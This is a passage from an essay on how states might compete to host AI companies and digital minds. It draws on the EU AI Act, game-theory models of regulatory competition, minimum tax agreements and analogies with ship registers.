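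Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 per cent to development costs. A company with large European sales would normally pay that rather than give up the market. Courts may be sceptical of companies that try to distance their systems from the market on paper. When people in Illinois sued Google over its use of facial data, Google argued that the state's privacy law didn't apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

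Sometimes a company applies one market's rules everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the EU. For example, Apple switched its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold doubt that the AI Act will have the same effect, at least in the short to medium term. Meta and Apple have delayed AI products in Europe or kept them out, so companies can evidently treat Europe separately. Software is also easier to vary by country than a phone's charging port.

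Their view comes from a game between governments and companies, which they develop in *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025). A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or look for a way round the rules, and the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Finally, a company can leave the market, as Google did in China when it refused to go on censoring its search results. When many governments play at once, there are four possible results:

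- Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion.
- Governments agree on common rules.
- One large market's rules spread to the rest.
- Countries insist on separate systems, even at a high cost.

Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to the last of these, with cooperation among allies where it benefits them. A government that tolerates differences between countries makes it easier for companies to exploit them, while one that tries to stop this may cut its companies and citizens off from foreign technology. The game sorts possibilities but doesn't assign them probabilities. Lancieri and colleagues also wrote in 2025, when the US Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a proposal it did not pass.

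Separate national systems would give digital minds a wider range of laws to choose from, but controls on chips and data would make moving between countries more expensive. In the model above, a higher moving cost lets every state charge more.

Current market rules would do little for digital minds. The AI Act protects people in the EU rather than the software that serves them. A closer precedent is the EU's ban on products made with forced labour, which applies from December 2027 and covers goods from anywhere in the world. A similar law could exclude services that depend on mistreated digital minds, but inspectors would need to know what happens inside foreign data centres. Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in a digital inspector that reports any crime it finds and then discards its memories so that no trade secrets leak, though the host state would still have to let the inspector in.

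### Warnings that companies will leave

Companies often tell governments that strict rules will drive them away. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. A few days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it has since opened offices in several EU countries. In 2025 OpenAI told the British government that investment and talent would go to countries whose rules encourage AI development.

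In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that such warnings exaggerate the cost of regulation. He draws on Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If Bradford is right, a country that scrapped its AI rules would still lack much of what attracts companies to the United States.

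Abiri also questions the claim that rivals have no rules. China has required security assessments for public AI services since 2023, and these assessments reportedly delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. An American company would be unlikely to escape regulation by moving there.

Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. He reports that British financial firms that completed a supervised trial with their regulator raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose which firms to admit, and the strongest were probably more likely to finish. He accepts that badly designed rules can do harm, and cites American banking reforms that raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

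His argument is mainly about whether rules slow innovation, not whether companies move. A rule could have little effect on a country's output and still persuade a few companies to leave. In one survey, 43 per cent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but they risked nothing by saying so, and many may have been thinking of American investors rather than British rules. The number of founders who actually move their headquarters would be much better evidence.

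Threats to leave can influence governments even when few companies carry them out. In the model, charges fall because minds could leave, and they would also fall if a government only believed that minds could leave. A company therefore has good reason to exaggerate how easily it can move.

### Agreed floors

States could agree on a minimum charge. In the two-state example, if the minimum were $15, the small state would charge $15 and the large state would respond by raising its charge to $22.50. The large state's revenue would rise from $14.7 million to about $16.9 million, and the small state's from $4.8 million to $5.25 million. Kanbur and Keen found that both countries gain from any minimum between the charges they would otherwise set.

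A single common charge would be harder to agree on than a minimum. If both states charged $15, no mind would have a reason to move, and the small state would collect only the $1.5 million from its own minds. Kanbur and Keen found that the small country loses from any common rate in that range. Its only advantage is a lower charge, which a minimum would let it keep, though with a smaller gap.

Agrawal adds a third state and lets some of them cooperate. With three states of equal size and moving costs of up to $30, each would charge $15 and collect $15 million. If two cooperated, they would charge $25 and the outsider would charge $20. Each of the two would collect about $21 million, and the outsider about $27 million. All three gain, but the outsider gains most, so each state would prefer that the other two cooperate. Ship registers such as Palau's benefit from a similar position to the outsider's,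 although port inspections limit how far a ship can escape the treaties its flag state ignores.

These figures measure government revenue. The minds would pay more under any of the agreements, so a minimum tax protects treasuries from competition at the expense of those who can move. A minimum standard of treatment, by contrast, could benefit the minds themselves.

The global minimum tax is the most ambitious floor that countries have agreed on. In 2021 more than 135 countries accepted that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country. If a host country taxes a company at 5 per cent, another country, usually the parent company's, can collect the other 10, so the host gains nothing by charging less than 15.

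In January 2026 governments agreed on large exceptions to the 15 per cent global minimum tax. If a group with an American parent pays less than 15 per cent in one country, other countries may no longer collect the difference, although the United States has its own minimum tax on the group's foreign profits. The host country can still charge the full 15 per cent. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so this exception covers most of the machines on which digital minds might run. Another exception lets companies count some tax breaks for real investment as tax paid.

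The original rules already favoured data centres by exempting profits equal to a percentage of the value of a company's buildings and equipment in the country. The percentage falls to 5 by 2033, but even then a data centre worth $10 billion could earn $500 million a year outside the minimum tax. The tax therefore bears less on the kind of investment that Argentina and India want than on profits that companies shift on paper.

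AI rules have no comparable floor. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain will pursue it when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The outline does not cover the treatment of digital minds, and a firm commitment to human control could even limit the independence a friendly state could offer them.

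### Owners and minds as choosers

A digital mind with legal rights and its own income could, like a shipowner, compare states and move to the one that suited it. States that wanted its taxes would have reason to protect it from theft, unauthorised copying and deletion, just as Winter expected states to protect investors. But it might also look for a state that let it impose risks on others, for example by running dangerous experiments. If states competed by allowing this, digital minds would benefit from laws that left others less protected.

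An owned mind is more like a member of a ship's crew, because its owner chooses the host state and may prefer the one that protects the mind least. Suppose a mind earns $3,000 a month for its owner and costs $2,000 a month to run, and the host state passes a law letting it rest for a tenth of its working time. It then earns $300 less, and the owner's monthly profit falls from $1,000 to $700. Moving the mind to a state without the law would restore the profit. A mind that kept its own earnings could already rest whenever it liked, so the law would give it no reason to leave.

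*Three kinds of digital minds governance* comes closest to making this argument. It distinguishes rules that prevent the creation of digital minds, rules that protect them from mistreatment and rules that bring them into society, for instance by letting them own property. It warns that local rules of the first two kinds might lead developers to create digital minds in other countries. Developers might also stay and hide the signs that a system is a digital mind. The essay does not compare owners with shipowners or consider whether states would compete for their business. Those steps are inferences from the shipping cases.

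The comparison with sailors is in some ways too hopeful. A sailor can turn down a job, join a union or sue after coming home. An owned mind may be unable to do any of these, and its owner may control whether it can communicate with outsiders. Human campaigners would have to speak for it, as the International Transport Workers' Federation does for abandoned crews, and they would have less influence once it had moved to a state where they couldn't vote.

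Requiring a mind's consent to a move would help, but not reliably. Bostrom and Shulman say that moving a mind between computers need not be wrong if the mind agrees. They also warn that an owner could design a mind to agree, or make huge numbers of copies of one that is unusually willing to work. A shipping company has to persuade each sailor separately, but an owner of digital minds would need only one compliant mind and a state that accepted its consent on behalf of all its copies.

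If an owner moved digital minds abroad, the owner's home state could regulate the owner instead of the machines. Britain, for example, can prosecute British citizens and companies for paying bribes abroad, and it could also forbid them to mistreat digital minds anywhere in the world. A company might respond by reincorporating elsewhere, but its directors would find it harder to give up their nationality. Bostrom and Shulman go further, arguing that society must be able to govern any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. That would require cooperation from every host state, and the states that gain most from lax rules would have the least reason to cooperate.

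Some groups of minds might not need to move. Bostrom and Shulman describe organisations of copies that share the same goals and are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. An organisation with copies in several countries can survive whatever one government does to the copies on its territory. It could also shift work between countries at almost no cost. With moving costs of at most $1, the two states in the model could charge only 70 and 40 cents. The host countries would probably need an agreement with one another to tax such an organisation.

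A small state would have particular reason to hesitate before offering minds full citizenship, because they could outvote everyone else. On the earlier assumptions, one very large data centre could house a million minds, more than the population of Luxembourg. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once anyone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, a democracy must either restrict their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. A state competing for minds might therefore offer them property rights and access to its courts but no vote. The minds would then depend on a government they could not vote out, though they could still threaten to leave.

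No state yet makes even that offer. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, and other American states have considered similar bills. In interviews in early 2026 with 29 researchers, lawyers and others with relevant expertise, most thought it was too soon to legislate on digital minds at all. Their reasons included scientific uncertainty and the risk of locking in bad rules. Many of them worked in AI safety in the United States or Britain, so views may differ in other countries.
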